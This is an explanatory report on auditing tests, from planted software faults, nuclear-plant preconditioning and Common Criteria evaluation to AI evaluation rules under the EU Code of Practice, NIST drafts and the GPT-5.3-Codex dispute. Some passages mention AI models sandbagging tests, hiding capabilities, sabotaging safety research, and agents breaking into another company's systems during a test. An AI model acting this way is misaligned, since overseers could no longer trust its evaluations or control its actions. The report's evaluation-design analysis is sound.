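An auditor can plant a fault and see whether the test catches it. The auditor can also check whether somebody prepared the equipment in a way that helped it pass, or run separate tests on the same product.

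### Planting a fault in the pump program

Suppose an auditor makes three faulty copies of the pump program, where A means low level and B means high pressure. The first two, "A only" and "A and B", appeared in the comparison of coverage measures. The third, "B only", ignores the level.

| Level, pressure | Correct: A or B | A only | B only | A and B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0,0) | off | off | off | off |
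| (1,0) | starts | starts | off | off |
| (0,1) | starts | off | starts | off |
| (1,1) | starts | starts | starts | starts |

The tests (1,1) and (0,0) catch none of the faulty copies, because all four programs give the same output when the signals are equal. The tests (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) catch all three, including "B only", which fails at (1,0).

Software engineers call a copy of a program with a small deliberate change a mutant, and the share of mutants that a set of tests detects is its mutation score. Here the two weaker tests score 0 out of 3 and the three better tests score 3 out of 3. But the score depends on which faults the auditor plants. The "exclusive or" program passes the three better tests but fails at (1,1), which is one of the two weaker tests, so an auditor who planted only that fault would conclude that the weaker set was better.

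Some changes also make no difference to the result. *Lecture 2*, from a software engineering course, uses the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. If someone replaces "less than" with "less than or equal to", no input can reveal the change, because either number is the right answer when they are equal. A tool can plant thousands of changes, but a person has to decide which of the undetected ones are harmless. The auditor also needs the source code and a working copy of the test set-up, which few outside inspectors get.

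### Do planted faults resemble real ones?

Inozemtseva and Holmes used planted changes to judge how well tests detect faults, so their doubts about coverage depend on whether those changes resemble programmers' mistakes. They studied that question with Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, which collected 357 mistakes that developers had found and fixed in five Java programs.

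For each real mistake, the researchers compared pairs of test sets that differed by one test. One set in each pair passed on the faulty program, while the other included a new or strengthened test that exposed the mistake. The researchers also planted about 230,000 small changes in the corrected programs. If planted changes are a fair substitute for real mistakes, the set that exposed the real mistake should also detect more of the planted changes.

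For 73% of the mistakes, the new test detected planted changes that the old tests had missed. In those cases, an auditor who reviewed the undetected changes could have found a clue to the missing test before anyone knew about the real mistake. But there were often few such changes to find. When the new test ran no statements that the old tests had missed, it detected only two more planted changes on average, out of several hundred for each mistake.

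For about 10% of the mistakes, a better tool could have planted something similar, such as two values in the wrong order. The remaining 17% didn't correspond to any change that a tool could sensibly plant. Most of these came from a wrong algorithm, which the developers had to modify or rewrite. In one case, a program tested whether either of two numbers was zero by checking whether their product was zero. That is correct in ordinary arithmetic, but a computer can also get zero from two nonzero numbers if their product doesn't fit in the space available.

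Just and colleagues then generated 35,141 sets of tests automatically. For 194 of the mistakes, some sets caught the mistake and others missed it. For 182 of those, the sets that caught the mistake also detected significantly more planted changes, even when the researchers counted only changes in code that both sets had run. The mutation score predicted detection of real mistakes better than statement coverage did in four of the five programs.

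This is fairly good evidence for using planted faults to compare sets of tests. But the researchers controlled for coverage and not for the number of tests, which made a large difference in Inozemtseva and Holmes's results. The sample also contains only mistakes that developers noticed, fixed and wrote a test for. The mistakes nobody has noticed, which worry an auditor most, may be different.

Earlier experiments were smaller and had conflicting results. Andrews (2005) concluded that mutants are similar to real faults, while faults planted by hand seem harder to detect. If so, an auditor who plants faults by hand may judge a set of tests too harshly. Just and colleagues point out that only one of Andrews's eight programs contained real faults, 38 in total, and that other researchers who repeated the work with a different tool found only a weak correlation. Researchers still disagreed on the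 question in 2018.

One undetected fault is often more useful to an auditor than the overall score. A developer can do little with a report that the tests detect 85% of the mutants, but will find it very hard to dispute that every test still passed after the auditor deleted the pressure signal.

### Breaking real equipment

An auditor could do the same with the relay version of the pump. An electrician disconnects the wire from the high-pressure contact, and the technicians run their usual procedure and still record a pass. The auditor now knows that the procedure can't detect a dead pressure contact, but not whether the real contact works (in the original example, it was broken all along). To find out, someone has to reconnect the wire and test high pressure alone.

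Engineers more often break equipment to see whether the rest of the system can handle the failure. According to the NASA software handbook page *SWE-192*, tests of safety-critical software should confirm that the system detects and recovers from the failures identified in the safety analyses. These can include hardware failures, failures at the connections between parts, and several hardware failures at once. NASA accepts that testers can't or shouldn't produce some conditions, such as the effects of radiation. It also wants them to try hazardous commands in a simulation first.

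A fault introduced for a test must resemble the real one closely enough to cause the same effects. Boeing's simulator test left out the false sensor reading, and the Mars Polar Lander team tested a stuck sensor but not a brief false signal. Auditors should therefore ask whether the testers introduced a fault, where in the system they introduced it, and how long it lasted.

The fault should also be small enough to test the acceptance criterion. A pump that doesn't turn will fail almost any procedure, but one that delivers slightly too little water may pass. NRC (1997) warned plants about "nonconservative" acceptance criteria in tests of safety-related pumps, meaning criteria that err on the unsafe side. To check for this, an auditor could have the plant reduce the flow to just below what the accident analysis requires and see whether the technicians still record a pass.

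Deliberately introducing a physical fault takes equipment out of service, and someone might forget to remove the fault afterward. NRC inspectors already check that plants control the temporary wires and disconnected leads they use in ordinary tests, and that they return equipment to the state needed to respond to an accident. A deliberate fault needs at least as much care. If a plant has a spare panel or a realistic simulator, it makes sense to introduce faults there first.

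### What happened to the equipment before the test

A valve that has to open in an accident may stand still for three months between tests. Technicians time its opening to catch stiffness early, because a stiffer valve opens more slowly. Greasing a sticking valve just before the test is unacceptable preconditioning, but simply opening and closing it beforehand can have the same effect, because the movement may free it.

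The NRC gave preconditioning a lot of attention in the late 1990s. It added guidance to an inspection procedure through *Change Notice 96-024*, then issued an information notice, *Preconditioning of plant structures, systems, and components before ASME code inservice testing* (1997). Its guide for inspectors, *Maintenance* (1998), describes cases from inspection reports.

One plant had pairs of valves, A and B, that a single hand switch opened together. Each quarter, the operator turned the switch and timed valve A as it opened, then closed both valves and turned the switch again to time valve B. If valve B had been sticking, the first movement might have freed it before anyone timed it. The NRC issued a violation. The plant could have avoided the problem by timing both valves on the first movement.

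A procedure can undermine a test without anyone intending it. At another plant, the written procedure told technicians to inspect, clean and lubricate several circuit breakers before the test that was supposed to record their "as found" condition. A procedure for hydrogen analysers had technicians adjust a gas flow before they took the as-found readings. An auditor who only compared the technicians' actions with these procedures would have found no errors.

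Preconditioning can also come from the schedule. Plants often combine jobs during an outage, so they may service a valve and then use one test both to check that work and to satisfy the periodic requirement. The test shows that the valve works now, but not whether it would have worked before it was serviced, so the plant loses evidence about whether it tests the valve often enough. In another of the NRC's examples, workers prepared a diesel generator for its main test by lubricating it and turning it over with compressed air. The next job on the schedule was a test of the valves that admit the air, which the workers had just operated.

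The regulations that the NRC usually cites in these cases require plants to follow suitable procedures and to test under suitable, controlled conditions. They were not written with preconditioning in mind. In its guide, the agency goes further and treats an activity that produces an acceptable result at that particular time as outside the "intent" of its regulations. The NRC used the purpose of a rule to demand more of the plants, and it gave them fair warning by publishing its interpretation with examples.

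### When preparation is legitimate

Testing everything as found could damage equipment or injure someone. The NRC allows preparation that protects people or equipment, or follows the manufacturer's recommendations, if the benefit outweighs what the plant would learn from an as-found test. The plant should evaluate and document the preparation in advance.

Diesel generators made by Transamerica Delaval tended to collect water in their cylinders, which could wreck the engine when it started. Plants are therefore allowed to turn these engines over slowly to clear the water before a planned start. But they can do this for only a limited number of starts a year and must make some starts without doing so, since nobody would clear the cylinders before an emergency. The same preparation may be unacceptable for a type of diesel that doesn't collect water.

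The rules for venting gas from a pump are similar. A plant may vent the pump every week and test it at random times. If it vents the pump immediately before each test, it needs a technical evaluation showing that the amount of gas wouldn't have impaired the pump. If too much gas comes out, the plant has to assess whether the pump could have worked before venting. This seems a good compromise, because the plant protects the pump and keeps a record of the condition that venting removed.

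The NRC gives inspectors five questions to consider:

- Does the practice ensure that the equipment will pass?
- Would the equipment have failed without it?
- Does it bypass or hide the as-found condition?
- Does the plant routinely do preventive maintenance just before the test?
- Does it do the maintenance then only because that suits the schedule?

If any answer is yes and the practice fits the definition of unacceptable preconditioning, the inspector considers whether the plant has broken a regulation. The second question is the most important but often the hardest to answer, because the preparation has destroyed the evidence. Inspectors can answer the last two from work orders and test dates. They are supposed to consult a specialist branch before making a final decision, so that plants get consistent treatment.

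The NRC's instructions for 2026 keep the core of the 1998 guide's definition and refer inspectors with concerns to that guide. They also cover faulty measuring instruments, which can make weak equipment appear to pass. If an instrument fails its calibration check, inspectors should find out whether the plant has identified every test that used it and compared the error with each result. The error is more likely to invalidate a reading that only just passed than one that passed by a wide margin.

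Checking for preconditioning takes little effort, since it mostly means comparing dates and reading the opening steps of a procedure. The auditor needs maintenance and test records, and some knowledge of how the equipment wears. Finding no preconditioning shows only that the test measured the equipment in its normal condition. Workers could test the emergency generator in January without changing anything in its room, and the room could still overheat in July.

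### Tests by someone else

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. Evaluators follow Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022). Its current users include ND iTC (2025), a group that writes security requirements for network devices. How much the evaluators do depends on the level of assurance the developer is aiming for.

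Evaluators begin with the developer's own tests and a table, supplied by the developer, that matches those tests to the product's security interfaces, the points where users and other programs can reach its security functions. The evaluators check that the table is accurate. Above the basic level, they also check whether the steps and expected results adequately test each interface. At the basic level the table may have gaps, and the evaluators make up for poor coverage by running more tests themselves.

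At the most thorough level, the tests must include every value for which the product should behave differently. Suppose a program receives a message along with a number giving the message's length. The developer needs to test only a few typical lengths, but must also test special cases such as zero and the maximum. An attacker might send a message longer than the number indicates. If the developer hasn't tested this, the evaluators can test it themselves or have the developer do it.

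A stricter form of evaluation also covers the order of the tests, which can hide a fault much as preconditioning does. For example, Common Criteria evaluators might examine a random number generator that must be initialised before its numbers are safe to use. If the developer always initialises it first, the tests never show what happens when it is used uninitialised. That may be acceptable if users have clear instructions. But if an attacker can trigger the generator before it is initialised just by trying to log in, the developer has to test that case.

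Next, the evaluators repeat a sample of the developer's tests on equivalent equipment. If the results don't match and the developer can't explain why, the evaluators may enlarge the sample. Repeating tests is a good way to catch careless or invented records, but it doesn't reveal a badly designed test. An evaluator who repeated the pump's original test would also see the pump start.

The evaluators also devise their own tests. They should try most of the interfaces at least once, giving priority to those that matter most for security, are complex or offer unusual features. They must record each test in enough detail for another evaluator to repeat it, and they may improvise when they see interesting behavior. An evaluator who wrote a pump test from the words "low water level or high pressure" would quite likely try each signal alone, simply because they hadn't written the first procedure.

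In the simplest form of independent testing, Common Criteria evaluators work from the specification and the user instructions, without the developer's tests. In the fuller form, they also use the developer's tests to decide where to look. This saves effort but makes the evaluators less independent, because they may pick up the developer's assumptions about what can go wrong. They could reduce this risk by drafting a few tests before reading the developer's.

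Independent testing needs the most access, including the product, its design documents and often the developer's special equipment. It also takes skilled people, so evaluators test a sample instead of everything. They judge these tests largely by whether the product behaves as specified, but they also search separately for weaknesses an attacker could use, which gives them some chance of finding a problem the specification doesn't mention.

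### Hazards that nobody has thought of

All of these checks would probably have missed the broken-phase problem at Byron. Disconnecting phase C in a realistic simulation would have exposed it at once, but only if someone had thought to disconnect one phase instead of all three. The relays were in good order, so they would have passed a test of their as-found condition. An independent tester working from the design would have confirmed that both relays had to respond before the plant switched to its generators, as the designers intended.

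Auditors sometimes find such a hazard by luck. A mutation tool changes code indiscriminately, so a change that the tests miss may reveal a situation that neither the developer nor the auditor had considered. But the tool can alter only code that exists, and Byron's problem was a missing function. An improvised test may also reveal a hazard, as happened when an engineer pressed the Mars lander's touchdown button too early. Auditors can't rely on such luck, although leaving testers some unscheduled time makes it a little more likely.

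NASA uses a more deliberate method. Its software assurance staff trace known hazards down to the software requirements, then work up from the requirements to look for unexpected behaviour and new hazards the software could create. Their findings go back into the hazard analysis and may lead to new requirements. This takes far more time than rerunning a test, and it still depends on what the staff can imagine. If they find a new hazard, the project needs a test for it, and the auditor can plant the corresponding fault to see whether the test fails.

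## Do standards and laws for AI evaluation leave the same gaps?

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, or whether its safeguards work. A developer may run one because a law, a standard or its own policy requires it. An auditor can read those texts as safety requirements and check what each one requires the developer to test, what purpose it states, what counts as a pass and who judges whether the test is good enough.

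Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help a criminal gang break into a hospital's computers. It gives the model 200 multiple-choice questions about computer security. The model has no software tools, gets one attempt at each question and refuses to answer many of them because of its safety training. It scores 45%, which is below the developer's limit of 60%, so the developer records the risk as low.

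A real gang would give the model tools, let it try many times, and look for ways around its refusals. The quiz could therefore produce a false pass, much as the pump test did.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. *Article 55*, reproduced on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, sets out the main ones. Developers must evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks". A systemic risk is, roughly, one that comes from the capabilities of the most powerful models and could affect the whole European market, for example by endangering public health or security.

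This requirement includes its purpose, unlike the 40-metre limit on Mars Polar Lander. A developer might argue from the word order that the purpose applies only to adversarial testing, but that wouldn't help much, since the next item in activeMind.legal's *Article 55* is a separate duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

The hospital quiz might count as "standardised" if many developers use it, but it would be hard to call it the state of the art. The two terms can also conflict, because a new and better test hasn't had time to become standard. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". The testing clause sets neither a method nor a pass mark, so someone else has to supply both.

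### The Code of Practice

Much of the detail is in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. Signing is voluntary. Developers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's powers to demand information, get access to a model or recall it were due to take effect on 2 August 2026.

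Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code on systemic risks. Signatories accept that its commitments "shall be interpreted in light of the objective to assess and mitigate systemic risks". According to the Code, this is particularly important because AI is developing so quickly. Few of the aviation or nuclear documents tell an auditor so directly to read a requirement by its purpose.

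A developer can also appeal to a requirement's purpose. The Code encourages alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. A signatory may also replace some listed security measures with others that serve the same objective, but must justify the substitution in a report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. This resembles the payment-card standard's flexible route.

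The drafters also defined some of the vague words. "Appropriate", which appears throughout, means "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose of systemic risk assessment", or of reducing that risk. A developer therefore has to explain how the quiz helps to assess the risk, and can't defend it just by pointing out that other companies use it. The definition still doesn't settle what is appropriate in a particular case.

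The Code's appendix on evaluations deals with most of the quiz's faults. The requirements in the table are paraphrases.

| Fault in the hospital quiz | What the Code requires |
| --- | --- |
| The model has no tools | Match the tools and other software that the model is likely to have in use |
| Nobody tries hard to get good answers | Match the ability of likely attackers to get the most out of the model |
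| Refusals lower the score | Give testers, as appropriate, the version with the fewest safety measures |
| The model may recognise the test and do badly on purpose | Minimise the risk of such deception |
| Answering questions is unlike attacking a hospital | Make sure the result is a usable guide to behaviour outside the test |
| The list of questions is fixed | Include open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour |

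The Code also requires developers to test their safeguards under attack. The hospital quiz does not separate the model's ability from its willingness to answer, so a low score could mean that the model knows little about hacking or that it refused. A developer who tests the two separately can find out what a gang would gain by getting past the refusals.

The NRC also wants realistic test conditions, but its inspectors can rely on existing accident analyses. An AI developer has to work out for itself what an attacker might do. The Code requires the developer to write scenarios for each systemic risk and use them in its tests. If the developer never thinks of an attack on a hospital, its tests may miss that risk even if they match all its scenarios.

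### What the Code leaves to the developer

A signatory decides what counts as a pass. It divides each main risk into levels based on what a model can do, and explains how it will use those levels to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The levels must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the one the model has reached.

A developer can measure "60% on the quiz" much more easily than "gives a gang substantial help", so a requirement for measurable levels can encourage it to use the quiz score as a stand-in for the harm. The Code partly guards against this by requiring the developer to justify its limit and leave a safety margin, in case the test underestimated the model or someone gets around the safeguards. An auditor should ask where the 60% came from and what a model that scored 59% could do with tools.

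The requirement for realistic tests has a gap too. The Code calls this "external validity", meaning that the results are a usable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A developer may demonstrate it by, for example, documenting the test environment and how it differs from the real world. The hospital developer could write an honest page about the missing tools and claim to have met the requirement. The rule about interpretation gives the AI Office good grounds to reject that claim, because describing a difference doesn't reduce the risk, but somebody there would have to read the page and object.

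A developer must normally also have independent outsiders evaluate the model, with two exceptions. One applies when the developer searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still finds no one qualified. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty. This exception is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but an auditor should check what access, time and money the developer offered them.

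The other exception applies to a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, called the reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on lightweight tests of general ability and of the risk in question, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also not foresee any materially different way for harm to occur, or know of any difference between the models that would materially increase the risk.

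A reference model that was on the market before the Code appeared need not have been through the Code's full assessment, but the developer must know enough about it and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The exception saves work when a developer makes a small change to a familiar model. But the comparison covers only differences the developer knows about, so it can miss one that an outside evaluator might have found. Boeing's reuse of safety work from the previous 737 had a similar weakness.

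The strict rules on evaluations apply to the full assessments that a developer must complete before putting a model on the market. Developers may use lighter tests at other times, so the quiz would be acceptable as an early check during development, as long as nobody treated a low score as proof of safety.

### Guidance from NIST and others

American guidance on these tests is voluntary. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published a draft called AI 800-2 and invited comments until the end of March. It was still a draft in July, when an international network of government AI institutes referred evaluators to the draft in its best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026).

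The NIST draft covers automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a computer runs and scores. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*, evaluators should begin by recording what they want to measure and how they will use the result. They should also record what each benchmark measures, and whether that is their actual target or only a proxy for it. The hospital developer would have to write down that its quiz is a proxy for the ability to attack computers. It could still use the quiz, but an auditor would no longer have to discover the gap.

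The draft also recommends that evaluators qualify their claims. For example, an evaluator could fairly claim that "the model answered 45% of the questions correctly", but not that "the model poses a low risk to hospitals". In a separate discussion of open questions, NIST observes that claims about an AI system's capabilities often don't match what the benchmark measures.

In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers told NIST that the draft should go further, borrowing ideas from aviation and nuclear standards, including DO-178C. The draft concentrates on capability, which evaluators usually measure by the share of tasks a model gets right. They argue that this hides how consistently the model behaves and how serious its failures are. For example, one agent (a model that acts by using tools) might present a correct answer in the wrong format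 while another deletes a company's database, and each would count as failing one task.

Consistency matters for the same reason. If an agent has a 70% chance of completing a task each time it tries, its chance of succeeding five times in a row is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Someone who saw one successful run could easily think the agent had mastered the task. In a study of 14 models, the Princeton group ran each task five times and found that accuracy had risen steadily while overall reliability had improved only marginally. The group called these findings preliminary because they came from a limited set of benchmarks.

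Five runs can show that an agent is unreliable, but they will probably miss a rare catastrophic failure. If such a failure occurs once in every 100 runs, five runs will miss it about 95% of the time. The draft already lists measuring worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice, and the Princeton group wants evaluators to report the worst outcomes alongside the average. These measures would help only if the tests were long or hard enough to produce those outcomes.

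The international network's document (NAAIMES) covers less ground. It excludes how to build an evaluation, how to interpret the results, and adversarial tests of safeguards. A developer who ran the hospital quiz could follow every practice in the document and still have a badly designed test, or draw the wrong conclusion from a good one. The document states these limits openly, so it would mislead only someone who cited it as proof that a test was adequate.

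In August 2026 NIST opened comments on another draft, AI 200-2, which gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own assessments, starting from what they need to know about an AI system and choosing tests to suit. A commentary in Corporate Compliance Insights notes that the draft warns about Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure can stop being useful once people aim for it. The RAV4's one-sided crash protection is an example. The commentary advises companies to consider whether an assessment could give them the information they needed, rather than treat it as something to have "passed". That is sound advice, but the organisation still chooses the objectives, so a company that never thinks about hospitals won't design a test for them.

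The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a series on testing AI, numbered 42119. According to ISO (2025), the second part applies an older set of software-testing standards to AI and uses a system's risks to identify suitable tests. This connects the test to a hazard, provided the hazard is described well. A developer who lists "helps criminals attack a hospital" as a risk has a reason to reject the quiz, while one who lists only "gives wrong answers about computer security" may find it suitable.

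The third part of the series covers verification and validation, including simulation and formal methods. ISO gives it an edition date of October 2025 and lists it as in the final stages of publication. The second part costs 159 Swiss francs, so a member of the public who reads that a company followed it has to pay to find out what the company did.

### Hiring tools in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the law aims to make hiring more transparent, fair and accountable. Employers must have each tool independently audited for bias every year, publish the audit and tell candidates about the tool. None of these duties requires employers to achieve a particular result.

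The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and how accurately it checked employers.

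The Comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, while the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Employers might have had good explanations for some of the 17, but the difference between the two counts is too large to dismiss as a few borderline decisions.

Part of the problem was that the department could see so little. In a summary republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Comptroller said that the department had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit. An inspector who finds no audit on a company's website can't tell from the site whether the company doesn't use such a tool, believes its tool falls outside the law's definition, or is breaking the law.

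Complaints don't solve this, because job applicants often don't know a tool has screened them. The employers who most need checking may therefore leave the least evidence. To find them, the department would have to ask employers what software they use, or get customer lists from the companies that sell it. RiskTemplate says the Comptroller's 13 recommendations push the department towards more active enforcement, and DCI Consulting reports that the city promised improvements.

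Even perfect enforcement of the duty to publish would not ensure that the audits were good. An auditor might test a tool on applicants very different from those who apply to a particular employer. An inspector who checked only that the published audit existed would accept it, though it might reveal little about how the tool treats that employer's candidates.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In New York, the department often couldn't tell whether an employer had to publish an audit. OpenAI's critics, by contrast, could read the company's commitments but disagreed with OpenAI about what the words required.

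OpenAI rates its models under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had said it would not release a model rated "high" in any of the framework's risk areas until safeguards were in place. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software. The safety report for the release, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, describes it as the first launch OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but treated it that way as a precaution.

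The disagreement was about which safeguards this rating required. The framework includes safeguards meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before release. California requires large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law* (2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI broke this law.

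OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but replied that the Midas Project had misread it. The company had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report. Fortune reported that OpenAI interprets the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for a long time.

The two readings differ only for a model that has high cyber risk but lacks long-range autonomy. The Midas Project would require the safeguards for that model, but OpenAI would not, because it reads the requirement as applying only to models with both.

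Neither side's reading clearly fits the purpose of the safeguards better. OpenAI could argue that a model which can't work alone for long has little opportunity to carry out sabotage, so the safeguards would add a burden without much benefit. The Midas Project could answer that the safeguards are partly meant for models that hide their abilities. If such a model underperformed in the autonomy test, OpenAI's reading would remove the safeguards when they were needed.

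The timing is a stronger reason for concern, because OpenAI published its clarification with the first model to which this rule mattered in cybersecurity. A nuclear plant can ask the NRC to make its reading of a licence official. OpenAI had no equivalent outside body to ask, but it did at least publish its reading. An auditor would want to see internal documents from before the release to check whether OpenAI's staff already read the rule this way.

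It isn't clear whether California has taken any action over the allegation. The question came up again in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company's systems during a test. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misaligned models inside the company, but these doubts don't show who was right in February.

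A law that holds companies to their own commitments makes vague promises safer for them, because a precise promise gives critics something to check. This is a reason for regulators to judge the content of a company's framework as well as whether the company followed it.

### Following a framework or judging it

The EU's Code requires each signatory to reassess its framework within 12 months of putting a model on the market, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works properly or staff aren't following it. The reassessment covers adherence and adequacy separately. Under "adherence", the signatory records any departures from the framework and the reasons for them. Under "adequacy", it judges whether the framework suits the risks of its models, both now and over the next year.

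The hospital developer could have a perfect record on adherence, because its framework calls for the quiz, its staff ran it, and the score was below the limit. No one would question the quiz itself unless they also assessed adequacy.

However, the developer makes both assessments itself. The Code also expects the developer's board, or a similar body, to get assurance about adequacy from internal auditors and, where appropriate, from outsiders. This is better than leaving the judgement to the people who wrote the test, but internal auditors still work for a company that wants to release the model.

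The table compares this arrangement with the other checks in the two disputes and in the Code.

| Check | Who does it | Did people follow the rules? | Are the rules or tests good enough? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assessing a framework under the Code | the developer | yes | yes |
| Outside evaluation under the Code | independent evaluators | not directly | indirectly, by testing the model |
| Enforcing Local Law 144 | a city department | yes | not the main task |
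| The Comptroller's audit | state auditors | repeated some of the city's checks | judged whether enforcement worked |
| The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint | a watchdog group | yes | no |

Outside evaluators can provide the most direct evidence that a test is bad. If they give a model tools and it breaks into a simulated hospital network, they have shown that it has an ability a quiz could miss. To count as independent under the Code, they must not depend on the developer for finances, operations or management. This rule is stricter than the FAA's arrangement with delegates, whom the manufacturer often pays.

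Outsiders who repeat the developer's quiz would get the same low score, so they need time and freedom to design their own tests. The Code requires adequate access and resources, and gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most risks and methods. For an unfamiliar model, that is a short time to design a realistic attack, carry it out and analyse the results.

A framework can also be too general to check. METR (2025), a template from an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes a commitment to maintain standards for "internal validity, external validity, and reproducibility", which are the Code's own terms. If a company copied these terms without adding methods, its framework would only restate the company's duty, and an auditor couldn't tell from the framework whether the quiz met that duty.

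Comparing companies' methods is more informative. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers reported about getting the best performance from their models with the Code's requirements. The details include whether testers gave a model more computing time and whether they counted one success in five attempts as a pass. An outsider can use these details to spot a test that gave the model too little help, but only if the developer described the test accurately.

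The AI Office gets better access than an outside researcher. A signatory must give the office the full framework, the results of the relevant evaluations and the reasons for accepting the risk. The report must also describe foreseeable conditions in which those reasons would no longer hold. For the hospital quiz, one such condition is that users can connect the model to hacking tools. If they already can, the developer's own report shows that its reasons for accepting the risk don't hold.

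The report must include at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If the model refused to answer half of the questions, the chance that five examples contain no refusal is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so the AI Office would almost certainly notice. If a software fault had spoiled one answer in ten, five examples would include no spoiled answer about 59% of the time. Bringing that below 5% would take 29 examples. The AI Office can ask for more examples, and it should do so whenever a score is close to the developer's limit.

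The AI Office may have too few staff to review all this material closely. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have these duties, but they still wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. In 2025 they warned that the unit had few staff, who constantly faced urgent deadlines. A busy official can confirm that a report contains five examples from each test, but may not have time to judge whether the test was any good.

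## What have audits of AI tests found?

Officials who can't check every AI developer's tests can still learn from researchers' audits of well-known ones. Most of these tests are benchmarks, which outsiders can often audit because the tasks are public.

An auditor can treat a benchmark as a test procedure. The ability or safety property it is named for corresponds to the requirement's intent, and its scoring rule is the acceptance criterion. A false pass means a model is scored as having an ability it lacks, and a false fail is the opposite error.

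Construct validity is how well a measure captures what it is named for. The idea comes from psychology, where nobody can observe a property such as personality directly. If a "reasoning" benchmark has high construct validity, a high score is good evidence that the model can reason. If its construct validity is low, the model may have memorised the answers. The hospital quiz had low construct validity as a measure of the ability to attack a hospital.

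### A review of 445 benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of construct validity in benchmarks for language models. They used a keyword search to narrow 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 2,189. A language model then removed off-topic papers, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers checked those by hand and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

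| What the reviewers looked for | Share of benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Evidence that it is a valid measure of that | 53.4% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Complete real-world tasks | less than 10% |

Almost half of the definitions were contested. Benchmarks for alignment (whether a model behaves as people want) often measure something like "harmlessness", which has many possible definitions. A developer who reports a harmlessness score has therefore measured one version of it, much as a tester in a quiet room measures one version of "clearly audible".

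A benchmark can also inherit a limitation from its source. Some mathematics benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, an exam that students take without a calculator, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model could do well on these questions and still struggle with larger numbers.

A benchmark's validity also depends on the claim it is used to support. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, but they are more cautious about using it as evidence of general logical reasoning. An auditor should therefore start with the conclusion the developer wants to draw, then ask whether the benchmark supports it.

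The review judged how researchers designed and described their benchmarks, not how often the scores were wrong. A benchmark whose paper never discusses validity may still be a good one. Most papers had only one main reviewer. When two people reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the exact percentages may be somewhat unreliable. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without publishing at these conferences, and those may matter more to someone auditing a company.

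### Correct fixes that failed

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real problems in open-source software. Each task contains a description of a problem and the code as it was before a programmer fixed it. The model changes the code without seeing the original project's tests. It passes only if, judged by those tests, its change fixes the problem and breaks nothing else.

Programmers wrote those tests to check their own fixes, and someone else's fix may look quite different. OpenAI knew that some of the tests rejected correct answers. In 2024 it had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 for an improved version called SWE-bench Verified.

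OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of SWE-bench Verified, the improved version of the test. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each of 138 problems, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

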